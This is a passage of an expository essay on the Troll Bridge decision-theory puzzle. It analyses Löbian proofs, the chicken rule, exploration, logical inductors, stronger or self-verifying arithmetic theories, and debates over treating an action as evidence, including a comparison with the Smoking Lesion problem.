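Demski also considers an agent that crosses when there is a tie, and changes the troll so that it blows up the bridge after a tie as well. With the original payoffs this change seems unnecessary, because once PA proves that crossing yields −10, there is no tie. The order of the first two instructions doesn't matter, although a similar reordering saved the proof-based agent from the original troll. In either order, an agent that crosses must have P(cross) = 0 or expect more from crossing, which is all that step 3 requires.

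### Agents that cannot see every proof

Demski's agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it is already certain of every theorem of PA, which no computer program can be. A more realistic agent would be certain only of what it had proved so far, and might cross before it found the proof that crossing gets the bridge blown up. Demski replied that the argument needs only an agent that respects the proofs it has found and eventually finds this one.

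Some readers of the post objected that an uncertain agent doesn't need a proof in order to cross. It could use a rule of thumb that gives crossing a 99% chance of yielding 10. Demski answered that an uncertain agent must still accept a proof. Once the agent found the Löbian proof, it would become certain that crossing would cause the explosion and would ignore the rule of thumb.

This answer assumes that a Löbian proof exists, which depends on what □ means for a limited agent. If □φ means that PA proves φ, step 4 fails. PA may prove that crossing is bad even though the agent hasn't found the proof, so the agent may still expect crossing to go well. If □φ means that the agent's own search can find a proof of φ, step 4 holds, but Löb's theorem in its usual form no longer applies, because it is about everything PA can prove and a limited search covers only finitely many proofs.

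Demski chose the second meaning and replied that a limited theorem prover can still prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself. Andrew Critch, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proved such a version. He circulated it as a preprint in 2016 and published it in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

The theorem concerns a whole family of sentences, one for each number k. For Troll Bridge, let p(k) be the sentence "if the agent with computing budget k crosses, then U = −10". Let f(k) be the length of the longest proof that this agent can check, and let □ with the subscript f(k) mean "has a proof of at most f(k) symbols". Suppose the theory proves, for every k above some number, that

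□<sub>f(k)</sub> p(k) → p(k)

Then there is a threshold such that the theory proves p(k) for every k above it.

Critch's theorem assumes that the theory can describe computations and its own proofs, and can write the number k in roughly log k symbols. If the theory proves a sentence, it must also be able to prove that this proof exists, and there must be a known limit on how much longer the second proof is. The function f(k) must grow faster than log k, even after allowing for this extra length.

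These assumptions let us repair the argument. Suppose the agent with budget k checks every proof of up to f(k) symbols and is certain of whatever it proves. Step 4 then holds for the limited search, and Critch's theorem gives one general proof that covers every k above the threshold. Applying this proof to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so an agent with a large enough budget finds the proof for its own k and stays off the bridge.

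The readers' objection still partly holds, because the theorem doesn't cover agents below the threshold or agents that search selectively and miss the proof. Demski accepted that a limited search might not find the right Löbian proof. But it would be strange to rely on such limits, because an agent that could cross safely might lose that ability when someone gave it a faster computer.

Several people had told Critch that they expected limits on proof length to change how such agents behave. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he concluded from his theorem that infinite computing power did not cause the "weird Löbian behavior". He also suspected that the behavior could appear in reasoning systems other than formal logic.

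### From the chicken rule to random exploration

If the bridge is safe, why not let the agent find out by crossing it? An agent that faces the bridge many times could explore, which means occasionally taking an action at random to see what happens. But Demski argues that exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule. He connects them through four rules, where ε is a small positive number:

- If the agent proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action.
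- If the action has probability 0, the agent takes it.
- If the action has a probability below ε, the agent takes it.
- The agent takes the action at random with probability ε.

The rule about proof and the rule about probability 0 are the same if P assigns probability 0 to exactly the sentences that PA refutes. Raising the cutoff from 0 to ε makes sense for an agent that learns, because it has little experience of actions it hardly ever takes, so its expectations about them may be poor. Random exploration has much the same effect as the ε cutoff, but the unpredictability comes from an outside source rather than from the agent's own probabilities.

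Exploration also serves a similar purpose to the chicken rule. The chicken rule ensures that each action occurs in some model of the agent's theory, so that the agent can reason about it, while exploration ensures that the agent takes each action in some rounds and can learn from it.

A troll who objects to crossing for dumb reasons should therefore object to random crossing too. In each round of Demski's repeated version, the agent explores with a small probability, flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise, it follows the three instructions above but breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if it crosses and PA is inconsistent.

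Suppose PA proves that crossing in a certain round yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses in that round. The agent was certain that crossing would yield −10 and staying would yield 0, so it didn't cross for the payoff. Either it was exploring, or PA is inconsistent and the chicken rule made it cross. The bridge blows up in both cases. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays except when it explores.

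Here exploration produces evidence for the mistaken belief it was supposed to correct. The agent crosses only in exploration rounds, the bridge blows up every time, and the agent never sees what would happen if it crossed in an ordinary round.

All these versions of Troll Bridge depend on some form of the chicken rule, which Demski describes as a catch-22. Agents need the rule to block spurious proofs, but it gives the troll something to punish. He argues against simply dropping the rule, because spurious proofs are a much more common problem than trolls.

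### Logical inductors

Demski wasn't satisfied with an exploring agent that treats each new proof as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, because this is known to be a poor way to handle uncertainty about logic. Logical induction is a better method. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents it in full, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a shorter account.

The reasoner sets the prices in an imaginary market that opens once a day and sells shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays 1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price each day is the probability that the reasoner then assigns to the sentence. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. The traders are all the strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

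A trader exploits the market if, given what the theorem prover has proved so far, its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is an algorithm that sets prices no such trader can exploit.

This forces the prices to become sensible, often long before the theorem prover settles a question. Suppose that sentences of some easily recognised kind always turn out to be true, but the market keeps pricing them at 0.6. A trader that detects the pattern can buy them and make 0.4 on every share. This cannot continue forever in an inductor, so the prices must rise.

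Such algorithms exist for any theorem prover, and a computer can run them. The construction in *Logical Induction* goes through a list of all the traders, gives each a budget to limit its debts, and combines them into one trading firm. Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can exploit it.

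An agent can use these prices to make decisions. In round n, it uses the probabilities from day n to calculate the expected utility of each action and picks the better one, apart from occasional exploration. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski claims that this agent also ends up refusing to cross. It may first cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

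Demski omitted the proof of this claim, and nobody seems to have published a complete one. His earlier *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) contains a sketch, which he said he had not checked in detail. The agent in the sketch uses the prices from an early day, f(n) (for example, log n), to choose a policy, and the policy then uses the prices from day n to choose an action. The payoff is 5 for staying, 10 for crossing, and 0 for crossing while exploring.

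Suppose that by day f(n) the theorem prover has proved that crossing in round n pays 0, and that the agent crosses in that round anyway. If n is large enough, the prices on day f(n) already reflect the proof, so the agent has chosen a policy of staying. It must therefore have crossed because it was exploring, in which case the payoff is 0. So for large enough n, if there is a proof by day f(n) that crossing pays 0, then crossing does pay 0. Demski applies Löb's theorem and concludes that the agent eventually stays in every round except when it explores. A slower-growing f only delays this, because day f(n) still eventually comes late enough for the argument to apply.

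In a comment, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the argument. He thought it needed great care over the words "sufficiently large" and over Löb's theorem. He suggested testing it on a market in which a trader who badly wants the agent to cross starts with 90% of the money. Demski replied that if prices jump to 1 as soon as the theorem prover proves a sentence, a proof that crossing is bad will ruin this trader. He expected much the same if prices rise quickly after a proof rather than instantly, but he could see how the difference might block the argument.

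*Passing Troll Bridge*, a follow-up from February 2018, examined both kinds of inductor. It described Demski's proof as "rather sketchy" but concluded that an inductor whose prices jump to 1 probably does end up refusing to cross. For the standard inductor, it found an unexpected loophole in the budgets. A budget limits how much a trader can lose. Once the theorem prover has proved a sentence, buying shares in it can't lose money, so the budget no longer limits the purchase. A trader with very little money can then buy enough shares to overwhelm Christiano's rich trader.

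So a proof that crossing is bad would make a standard inductor believe it, however much money was on the other side. This is the step from proof to belief that the Löbian argument needs. Yet the post claims only that the loophole "appears to allow" a standard inductor to end up refusing to cross, which is weaker than Demski's claim that the agent eventually stops. (The post also describes an altered inductor, with a cap on such purchases, that seems to cross.)

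### Why punishing a learner for exploring is different

Many AI systems learn from rewards without proving anything about themselves. A simple reinforcement learner estimates the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes explores. A troll who blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses while exploring may permanently stop the learner from crossing. Demski doesn't count this as a true case of Troll Bridge, despite the resemblance.

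Suppose the learner explores in one round out of ten and flips a coin to decide whether to cross in those rounds, so that it crosses while exploring in one round out of twenty. If its first estimate for crossing is below 0, it crosses only when exploring and gets −10 each time, so its estimate stays below 0. If its first estimate is high enough to stay above 0 after an early explosion or two, it also crosses in the nine rounds out of ten when it isn't exploring, and gets 10 each time. It then averages about 8.9 per crossing, so it keeps crossing.

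The outcome depends on the learner's prior, which is what it believes before it has any experience. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski counts a problem as a real Troll Bridge problem only if the agent fails whatever its prior. If an agent stayed off the bridge only because it thought PA was probably inconsistent, its choice would be reasonable. The agent with the distribution P stays off the bridge no matter how likely it thinks PA is to be consistent.

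It isn't clear whether logical inductors pass this test. An inductor's prior consists largely of how much money each trader starts with, so Christiano's example amounts to an inductor with a strong prior in favour of crossing. The loophole suggests that no amount of starting money can outweigh a proof that crossing is bad. But one would still have to show that every standard inductor eventually encounters such a proof, and so far that argument is only a sketch.

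A stricter troll makes the reinforcement learner fail regardless of its prior. This troll blows up the bridge unless the learner has a history of successful crossings that justifies another one. No learner can build up such a history, because its first successful crossing would require one.

Demski rejects this version too, because he thinks a real Troll Bridge problem must leave the agent some way to cross safely. For the agent with the distribution P, the bridge would hold if it crossed expecting a good payoff. But a learner that faces the stricter troll gets hurt every time it crosses, and Demski sees nothing wrong with it staying away, just as he sees nothing wrong with a person learning not to reach into a fire.

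## What changes when an agent can prove its own consistency or inconsistency

The agent in Troll Bridge goes wrong because PA proves neither ¬□⊥ nor □⊥. The agent crosses only in the models of PA in which □⊥ is true, so it evaluates crossing by what happens in those models. An obvious remedy is to give the agent a theory that proves one of the two sentences.

### Adding the axiom that PA is consistent

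Let PA₁ be PA with ¬□⊥ as an extra axiom. The axiom is true, so PA₁ is sound. Suppose Demski's proof-based agent searches for proofs in PA₁, and the troll still blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA₁ proves that PA is consistent, so it proves cross → U = 10 in a couple of lines. The agent checks this sentence first, so it crosses and gets 10.

But this troll is testing a theory the agent no longer uses. In the story, the troll punishes crossing for a dumb reason, which for this agent would be an inconsistency in PA₁. So suppose the bridge blows up if the agent crosses and □₁⊥ holds, where □₁φ means "PA₁ proves φ". The proof by Löb's theorem then works line by line with □₁ in place of □, because it uses only the agent's code and some facts about provability that hold for every theory that contains PA and has axioms a program can list. So PA₁ proves cross → U =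 −10, and the agent doesn't cross.

PA₁ is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes the extra axiom, which means that PA proves □⊥. So □₁⊥ amounts to □□⊥, and adding ¬□□⊥ to PA gives a still stronger theory, PA₂. An agent that uses PA₂ crosses if the troll tests PA₁ but not if it tests PA₂. The same pattern continues as the sequence is extended, so an agent crosses exactly when its theory comes later in the sequence than the one the troll tests. It stays when the troll tests a later theory than its own because an inconsistency in one theory is also an inconsistency in every later one. Adding the whole infinite list of axioms doesn't help, since a program can list them and the proof applies to the resulting theory too.

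Fallenstein made a similar remark about the problem in which action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it. The proof that the agent gets 5 instead of 10 works only if the agent uses PA. Making an agent with a stronger theory fail in the same way requires a new problem matched to that theory.

An agent that uses PA₁ gets the 10 in Fallenstein's original problem. PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, then so is PA₁, and the agent takes action 1 on its first check. If PA also proved A ≠ 1, it would prove ¬□⊥, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. PA₁ proves that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA does not prove A ≠ 1, and therefore that A = 1 → U = 10.

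### What the optimality result guarantees

Fallenstein considered the reply that the agent's only fault was a weak theory, since everyone already knew that proof-based agents sometimes need stronger theories. Suppose action 1 is good if PA is consistent, and action 2 is good if PA is inconsistent. PA proves no payoff for action 1, and from this gap we can tell that the agent may choose badly. Fallenstein's other problem has no such warning sign.

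In this example, if the agent checks action 1 before action 2 at each payoff, it takes action 1 whenever PA is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent and action 2 is bad. The agent can prove no other payoff, so it takes action 2. Fallenstein had expected it to prove nothing and fall back on its default action.

Fallenstein had also proved that the proof-based agent, formerly called modal UDT, does as well as possible on a large class of problems if its theory is strong enough. These problems are provably extensional, meaning PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. For each one, there is a true sentence φ such that the agent gets the best payoff any agent can get if it uses PA with φ as an extra axiom.

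In the proof, φ is a list of the true payoffs of all the actions. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, and when it reaches the best achievable one, it can prove that some action leads to it. It can't stop earlier at a higher payoff, because it would then take the action it had found and, since its theory is sound, get a payoff that no agent can get.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, which Christiano had suggested. In this version, the agent does at least as well as any given rival of the same formal kind, provided the agent's theory can prove what the rival does and gets. A comment on that post adds that any axiom far enough up the ladder will do, because assuming that enough levels are consistent settles every sentence built only from □, ⊥ and the ordinary logical connectives.

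Demski's troll meets the condition because the payoff depends only on the agent's action and on □⊥, so any two agents that cross get the same payoff. The theorem then implies that some true axiom leads the agent to cross, and ¬□⊥ is one. This doesn't contradict the ladder, because the theorem applies to a problem fixed before the theory is chosen, whereas a troll that tests the agent's own theory depends on which theory the agent has chosen.

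Fallenstein guessed correctly, but had not tried to prove, that the other problem was not provably extensional. The counterexample uses a plain agent that always takes action 1 and an odd agent that takes action 1 only if PA is consistent and yet proves □⊥. By Gödel's second theorem, applied to PA₁, both conditions hold in some models of PA, and in those models both agents take action 1. The plain agent gets 10 because, in such a model, PA is consistent and proves that this agent takes action 1. The odd agent gets 0 because PA proves □⊥ in the model, and from this proves that the odd agent does not take action 1. PA₁ solved this problem anyway, so provable extensionality is sufficient for success but not necessary.

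### A theory that proves its own inconsistency

If the extra axiom is □⊥ instead, the resulting theory T is consistent but unsound, and it proves that both PA and T itself are inconsistent.

The troll can test either PA or T here with the same result. T is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥, and by Gödel's second theorem that happens exactly when PA is inconsistent. If Demski's agent uses T, it still looks for proofs of a payoff of 10 before proofs of 0, and for each payoff it checks crossing before staying.

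1. T proves that T is inconsistent, so T proves that every sentence has a proof in T, including cross → U = 10.
2. The agent checks that sentence first, so T proves that the agent crosses.
3. T also proves that the troll finds an inconsistency, so it proves U = −10.
4. T is in fact consistent. Having proved that the agent crosses and gets −10, it does not prove cross → U = 10, and the agent's first check fails.
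5. T has proved that the agent does not stay. It therefore proves stay → U = 10, because it counts the "if" part as false, and the second check succeeds.
6. The agent stays and gets 0, so the sentence it acted on is false.

So T proves that the agent will cross and that the bridge will explode. The agent instead stays where it is, expecting to get 10, although the bridge would have held if it had crossed.

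The proof about staying doesn't depend on the stream. If wading had a utility of −1,000, T would still prove stay → U = 10, and the agent would still wade. If the agent checks staying before crossing, the two actions swap roles. T then proves that the agent stays, so it vacuously proves cross → U = 10, and the agent crosses safely and gets 10. This is a very bad reason to cross, but the troll lets the agent pass because it tests only for consistency.

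A separate chicken rule doesn't help. As in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that uses T and has this rule takes whichever action the rule checks second, so if the rule checks crossing first, the agent stays.

T proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, but it never proves 0 = 1. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski similarly argued that an agent that uses PA doesn't know whether PA is consistent, but does believe that the world is, since it gives probability 0 to every contradiction it recognises. The reader he was arguing with replied that consistency can be expressed either by rejecting each contradiction "φ and not φ" directly or by an arithmetical sentence about numbers that code proofs, and that the troll tests the arithmetical sentence.

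### Proving consistency one number at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov has argued that the single sentence ¬□⊥ is a poor translation of what mathematicians mean by consistency, which is that no particular derivation ends in a contradiction. He would express this as a scheme, an infinite list containing the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for each number n. PA proves every sentence on the list. It can also verify a general procedure that turns any n into a proof of the sentence about n, and Artemov counts this as a proof of PA's consistency within PA. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, which is about the single sentence.

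A trivial procedure can produce, for any n, a PA proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. It first checks whether n codes such a proof. If n doesn't, the procedure writes the check out as a proof. If n does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including the required sentence. PA can verify that this procedure always succeeds, but the procedure would also succeed if PA were inconsistent. Artemov's procedure is less trivial and uses definitions of truth for sentences of limited complexity.

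Neither procedure gets the agent to cross the bridge. In a model of PA where □⊥ is true, any number that fits the definition of a proof of 0 = 1 is larger than every ordinary number. Every sentence in the scheme is still true there, and so is "the bridge blows up if the agent crosses". PA therefore still proves cross → U = −10.

The scheme would be enough if the troll checked only the first billion numbers for a proof of a contradiction. PA could then prove that the troll would find none, and the agent would cross. One could also change the agent to accept "every n has this property" whenever PA proves that each case is provable. The agent could then derive ¬□⊥ from the scheme, but it would be using a theory stronger than PA, and a troll could test that theory instead.

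### Theories weak enough to verify themselves

An axiom can refer to itself and assert that it is consistent with a given list of other axioms. Adding such an axiom to PA makes the theory inconsistent, because the new theory proves its own consistency and Gödel's second theorem applies to it. The logician Dan Willard spent many years constructing weaker theories that remain consistent when such an axiom is added.

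The relevant weakness is an unusual limit on multiplication. Some of Willard's theories prove that any two numbers have a sum, but none of these can prove that they always have a product. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), he reports that two of his ways around Gödel's theorem fail once the theory assumes that products always exist. Removing other axioms of PA may not help a theory avoid Gödel's theorem. A paper that Willard lists in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) extends a version of the second theorem to the arithmetic Q, which has products but no induction.

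Products matter because we code proofs as numbers. Joining two strings of symbols adds their lengths, which roughly multiplies their codes, so a theory that cannot prove that products exist may be unable to prove that two proofs can always be joined. Many of Willard's results also use a restricted kind of proof, the semantic tableau, which starts from the negation of a sentence and splits it into cases until every case contains a contradiction. Tableaux have no rule for using one theorem to prove another, and combining two tableaux into one can make the proof enormously longer.

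The Troll Bridge proof needs exactly these operations. It goes from a proof that the agent does not cross to a proof of cross → U = 10, then to a proof that the agent crosses, and combines the proofs into a proof of a contradiction. It then applies Löb's theorem, which cannot hold for a consistent theory that proves its own consistency. Such a theory proves □⊥ → ⊥, where □ now refers to the theory's own proofs, so Löb's theorem would give it a proof of ⊥. Eisenstat's argument in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also fails for such a theory, because it infers that a theory is inconsistent from its proof of its own consistency.

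Nobody seems to have tried Troll Bridge on an agent with a theory of this kind, but the basic case looks easy. If the theory proves its own consistency, and the troll tests for that same consistency, the theory proves cross → U = 10. The agent finds this on its first check, crosses and gets 10.

This depends on the troll and the agent using the same definition of proof. A theory may prove that no tableau yields a contradiction but be unable to prove the same about ordinary proofs, in which one theorem can be used to prove the next. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) lists a paper that aims only at theories that recognise "fragments" of their consistency in the ordinary sense. One axiom system in the 2011 paper has extensions that verify their own consistency in one sense, although no consistent extension of it proves its own tableau consistency.

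The agent would also have to do the rest of its reasoning without knowing that products exist, which is a strange handicap for an agent that reasons about computer programs. The handicap may be smaller than it sounds, because Willard found that one of his tableau constructions can include a generalised form of the floating-point multiplication that computers use. Still, weakening the agent's arithmetic seems an odd way to get it to cross the bridge.

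### Confidence without a proof

Perhaps the agent doesn't need a proof of its consistency and could simply be confident of it. Logical inductors do become confident in a limited sense. *Logical Induction* proves that, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor's price on day n for "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1. These sentences are all true and easy to recognise, so an inductor can't keep underpricing them.

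The probability that a logical inductor over PA assigns to ¬□⊥ approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. PA neither proves nor refutes this sentence, and an inductor does not become certain, even in the limit, about sentences its theory leaves undecided.

Assigning a high probability to PA's consistency (¬□⊥) doesn't make the agent cross, for the same reason that the agent with the distribution P doesn't cross. More confidence in PA only makes crossing less probable, and the agent still expects an explosion if it crosses.

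The agent would do worse if it were completely certain that it would never cross for the dumb reason, because that certainty would make it do so. Suppose the agent with the distribution P is certain that P(cross) is not 0. It gives crossing the same probability as "P(cross) = 0", so it must also be certain that it will not cross, which makes P(cross) equal to 0. The chicken rule then makes it cross, and the bridge blows up.

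In Demski's sketch for logical inductors, the troll punishes only exploration, and the consistency of PA doesn't affect the payoff. If the sketch is right, even an inductor certain that PA is consistent would learn to stay.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study self-trust that doesn't rest on proof. They ask when an agent that could rewrite its own future decisions would choose to leave them alone. To approve of a later self with the same theory, an agent that demands proof would have to prove that whatever the theory proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out if the theory is consistent. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to derive positive results from this observation.

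Armstrong's observation doesn't help the agent with the distribution P. The proof that stops this agent from crossing applies Löb's theorem to provability in PA, where the theorem does hold. P must then give probability 1 to whatever PA has proved.

The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* is that, under five assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers an action that rewrites its own decisions. An updateless agent chooses each action by the expected utility it would have assigned before making any observations. One assumption is that the agent knows its actions will come from its decision rule, although it needn't know which actions. Another, roughly, is that it expects at least as much utility from "whatever my rule picks as best" as from the best option itself.

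Demski and colleagues call the second assumption rather strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also needs a probability distribution that can reason about its own expectations, and the framework they suggest for this is not computationally feasible. They present all the results as mathematical sketches.

An agent can trust itself in this way and still stay off the bridge. Suppose it expects 0 from staying and −10 from crossing. It trusts its rule to pick the better action, so it expects to get 0 and sees no reason to rewrite itself. It trusts its comparison of the two values, but any mistake would be in the −10 estimate. The theorem also assumes a form of fairness, which the paper explains by the idea that it is unfair to punish an agent for the details of how it thinks. A troll that inspects the agent's reasons for crossing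 does not easily fit this assumption.

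## The view that the agent is right not to cross

Several people who commented on *Troll Bridge* thought that the agent needs no remedy because it isn't making a mistake. One of them, Gurkenglas, explained the agent's reasoning roughly as follows. Suppose I cross. Then I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so my logic is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Therefore, I should not cross.

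This is close to a complete proof. For Eisenstat's agent, it is the same five-step argument as before. Demski's agent needs one more case, because it might also cross after proving cross → U = 0. But crossing never yields 0, so PA would then have refuted crossing and proved cross → U = 10 as well, and the plain argument applies. The proof by Löb's theorem makes the agent's reasoning look more circular than it has to be, because it starts by supposing that crossing is bad, which this argument does not do.

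One reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* thought that arguments of this kind prove too much. The reader's example supposed that the agent crosses and that PA proves that crossing implies 1 = 2. Then PA is inconsistent, so 1 = 2 is "true" within PA, and by Löb's theorem crossing implies 1 = 2. The reader concluded that the Troll Bridge proof is also nonsense, because it reasons from an impossible supposition. Demski replied, correctly, that ordinary logic lets us suppose anything we like. The example's own flaw is that PA can conclude from □⊥ that 1 = 2 is provable, but not that 1 = 2. The Troll Bridge proof doesn't need to conclude that 1 = 2, because the troll blows up the bridge if □⊥ is true, which makes U = −10.

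One commenter thought the agent was using the wrong counterfactuals, but still granted that if the theorem is sound, an observer who has read the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer an inconsistency and expect an explosion. Demski agreed. The agent has read the same code and can prove the same theorems, so a defender of not crossing can fairly ask why the agent should expect anything else.

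The observer has to be more certain of the code than of arithmetic. A real engineer who saw such a program start to cross would suspect a hardware fault long before doubting PA, and a fault would leave PA consistent and the bridge standing. The problem rules out faults by stipulating that the agent does what its code says. This stipulation may be part of why the agent's certainty seems so odd to people, because they are used to machines that break.

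### Treating an action as information

This defence rests on a general principle that Demski calls the inferential theory of counterfactuals. According to this theory, we should reason about an action's consequences the same way we reason about new information. To find out what would happen if you crossed, you temporarily add "I cross" to what you know and see what follows.

How you add the sentence depends on how you represent what you know. With a probability distribution, you condition on it, which is ordinary EDT. With a list of axioms, you add it as an axiom and look for proofs. The proof-based agent's search for proofs of implications in PA is equivalent to this second method, because PA proves cross → U = −10 exactly when PA with "the agent crosses" as an extra axiom proves U = −10. Demski therefore counts proof-based choice as a form of EDT, in which the agent treats its own action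 as if it were an observation.

When the proof-based agent considers crossing, it adds "the agent crosses" to PA. PA proves that this agent crosses if and only if □⊥, so the result is the same as adding □⊥ to PA, which gives the consistent but unsound theory T of the last section. One commenter thought a logical counterfactual should do exactly this. The standard axioms of set theory, ZF, neither prove nor refute the axiom of choice, and asking what would be true if it held means asking what follows from ZF with that axiom added. The commenter thought that any undecided sentence should work the same way, and "the agent crosses" is undecided in PA.

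The inferential theory is attractive partly because it requires no separate account of counterfactuals, and it also fits much of what people mean by "would" in conversation. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that we can usually understand everyday counterfactuals as conditional probabilities from some other point of view, such as one's own at an earlier time or that of a reasonable third party who doesn't know all the details. For someone who knows that they came, "If it had rained, we would not have come" makes little sense as a conditional probability unless they go back to what they believed that morning. Demski doesn't think this analysis directly helps an agent that has to choose.

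Demski thinks the inferential theory is probably wrong because of Troll Bridge, even though he has a betting argument that an agent's expectations should match its conditional probabilities (covered in a later section). A theory that treats the crossing as information can hardly reject the inference that if crossing implies disaster and the agent crosses, disaster follows. So under almost every version of the theory, the agent doesn't cross. But this counts against the theory only if the agent ought to cross, or at least ought not to be certain of an explosion, and a defender of the agent denies both.

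### The Smoking Lesion

Philosophers have long used the Smoking Lesion problem to argue against EDT. In it, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Someone who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining cannot remove a lesion, while EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

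In *Troll Bridge*, Demski compares the two problems point by point:

| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden defect | The person has the lesion | PA is inconsistent |
| Its effect on the choice | The person tends to smoke | The agent crosses |
| Its other effect | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
| What stops the agent | Smoking is correlated with cancer | PA proves that crossing yields −10 |
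| Usual reaction | The person should smoke | The agent shouldn't expect an explosion |

Demski takes the comparison as further evidence that the agent's counterfactuals are wrong. He has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because the usual smoking lesion problem has never satisfied him.

Defenders of EDT have a well-known reply to the usual Smoking Lesion problem. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, and a person can notice the urge before deciding. Once they have noticed it, smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT lets them smoke. This reply doesn't work for Troll Bridge. The agent with the distribution P would have to know, before it chose, whether it was about to cross because P(cross) = 0. As we saw in the last section, if it were certain that P(cross) is not 0, that certainty would make P(cross) equal to 0. Demski has defended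 EDT at length against objections like the Smoking Lesion, but he says his defences fail against Troll Bridge.

The problems also differ in the source of the link between action and defect. The link between smoking and the lesion is a correlation. A doctor could measure it by counting how many smokers have the lesion, and might suspect that it wouldn't hold for someone who was choosing by decision theory. In Troll Bridge, the link is a theorem about the agent's own code. This helps the defence in one way, since the agent can't dismiss a theorem as a correlation that holds only for other people. But because these agents never cross, nobody can count how many of them blow up when crossing, so the agent's expectation is never tested.

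### Whether crossing controls arithmetic or only reveals something about it

Demski complained that the agent reasons as though it could control whether PA is consistent. Gurkenglas didn't see any control, and gave the example of a man who jumps off a roof if and only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise. In Gurkenglas's view, jumping shows that the man is insane, but he doesn't choose whether to be insane by choosing whether to jump. Gurkenglas also compared crossing to casting the Killing Curse in the Harry Potter books. On this account, only someone whose soul is already cracked can cast the curse, so casting it isn't what cracks the soul.

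Demski replied that the agent only behaves as if it controlled whatever its actions imply, because it picks the action with the best implications. He wasn't claiming that it had any opinion about causes. His complaint was the one that proponents of CDT have always made about EDT, that it treats correlation as causation, and a follower of EDT would reject that description too.

Another commenter objected to the word "control" because the dependence runs the other way. The consistency of PA determines what the proof search finds, and that determines whether the agent crosses. Demski said he agreed with all of this, and it is close to Eisenstat's remark that one step of the proof is "causally backwards". So the two sides can agree about what depends on what, but they disagree about whether an agent that is still deciding may reason from its action back to the search that would have produced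 it. Defenders think it may, because the action is evidence about the search whichever way the dependence runs.

Demski recalls discussions in which some supporters of proof-based choice went further, saying that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think its action controls the consistency of PA, and that the problem is therefore unfair. He accepts that whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based choice depends almost entirely on whether the agent is unreasonable to think this.

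In Newcomb's problem, the proof-based agent takes only the closed box because its choice determines what the predictor put in that box, although the predictor has already acted. If an agent can control a past prediction, the idea that it can control the consistency of arithmetic is less strange than it sounds. But the two cases seem to differ, because the predictor runs the agent's program, so the prediction depends on what that program returns, while the definition of a PA proof doesn't mention the agent. The inferential theory doesn't account for this difference, because it evaluates an action only by what can be inferred from it.

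### The rolling ball

One commenter wrote a speech in which the agent defends itself by arguing that it can control whether PA is consistent, and that everything else can too. Suppose someone who reasons in PA watches a rolling ball, then sees it both stop and keep rolling. PA would then be inconsistent, so the agent concludes that PA's consistency depends on the ball. The agent says the only reason to think nobody could see this is that it would be inconsistent, and someone who reasons in PA can't rule out that PA is inconsistent. In the same way, if the agent's code implies that it won't do something and it does it anyway, it makes PA inconsistent. The agent says that anyone who wants it to act differently should give it a new theory of logic.

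The commenter wasn't sure the agent was right, but thought its account was not obviously worse than Demski's.

Demski answered that PA proves that the ball doesn't both stop and keep rolling, so the agent can rule this out without knowing that PA is consistent. That seems right, and it shows how the ball differs from crossing the bridge. A ball that both stops and keeps rolling is an outright contradiction, which PA refutes, but PA doesn't refute "the agent crosses". It proves only that if the agent crosses, a proof of a contradiction exists, and the agent can consistently suppose that such a proof exists. The ball would be a better comparison for an agent in the five-and-ten problem that has proved it won't take the ten.

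Demski had no direct objection to the idea that one could control the consistency of PA by doing something PA says one won't do, but he had indirect ones. It seemed absurd to him to be certain that the bridge will collapse, and more absurd that, in a sense, the agent believes this only because it believes it. He also objected that agents that think this way get poor results.

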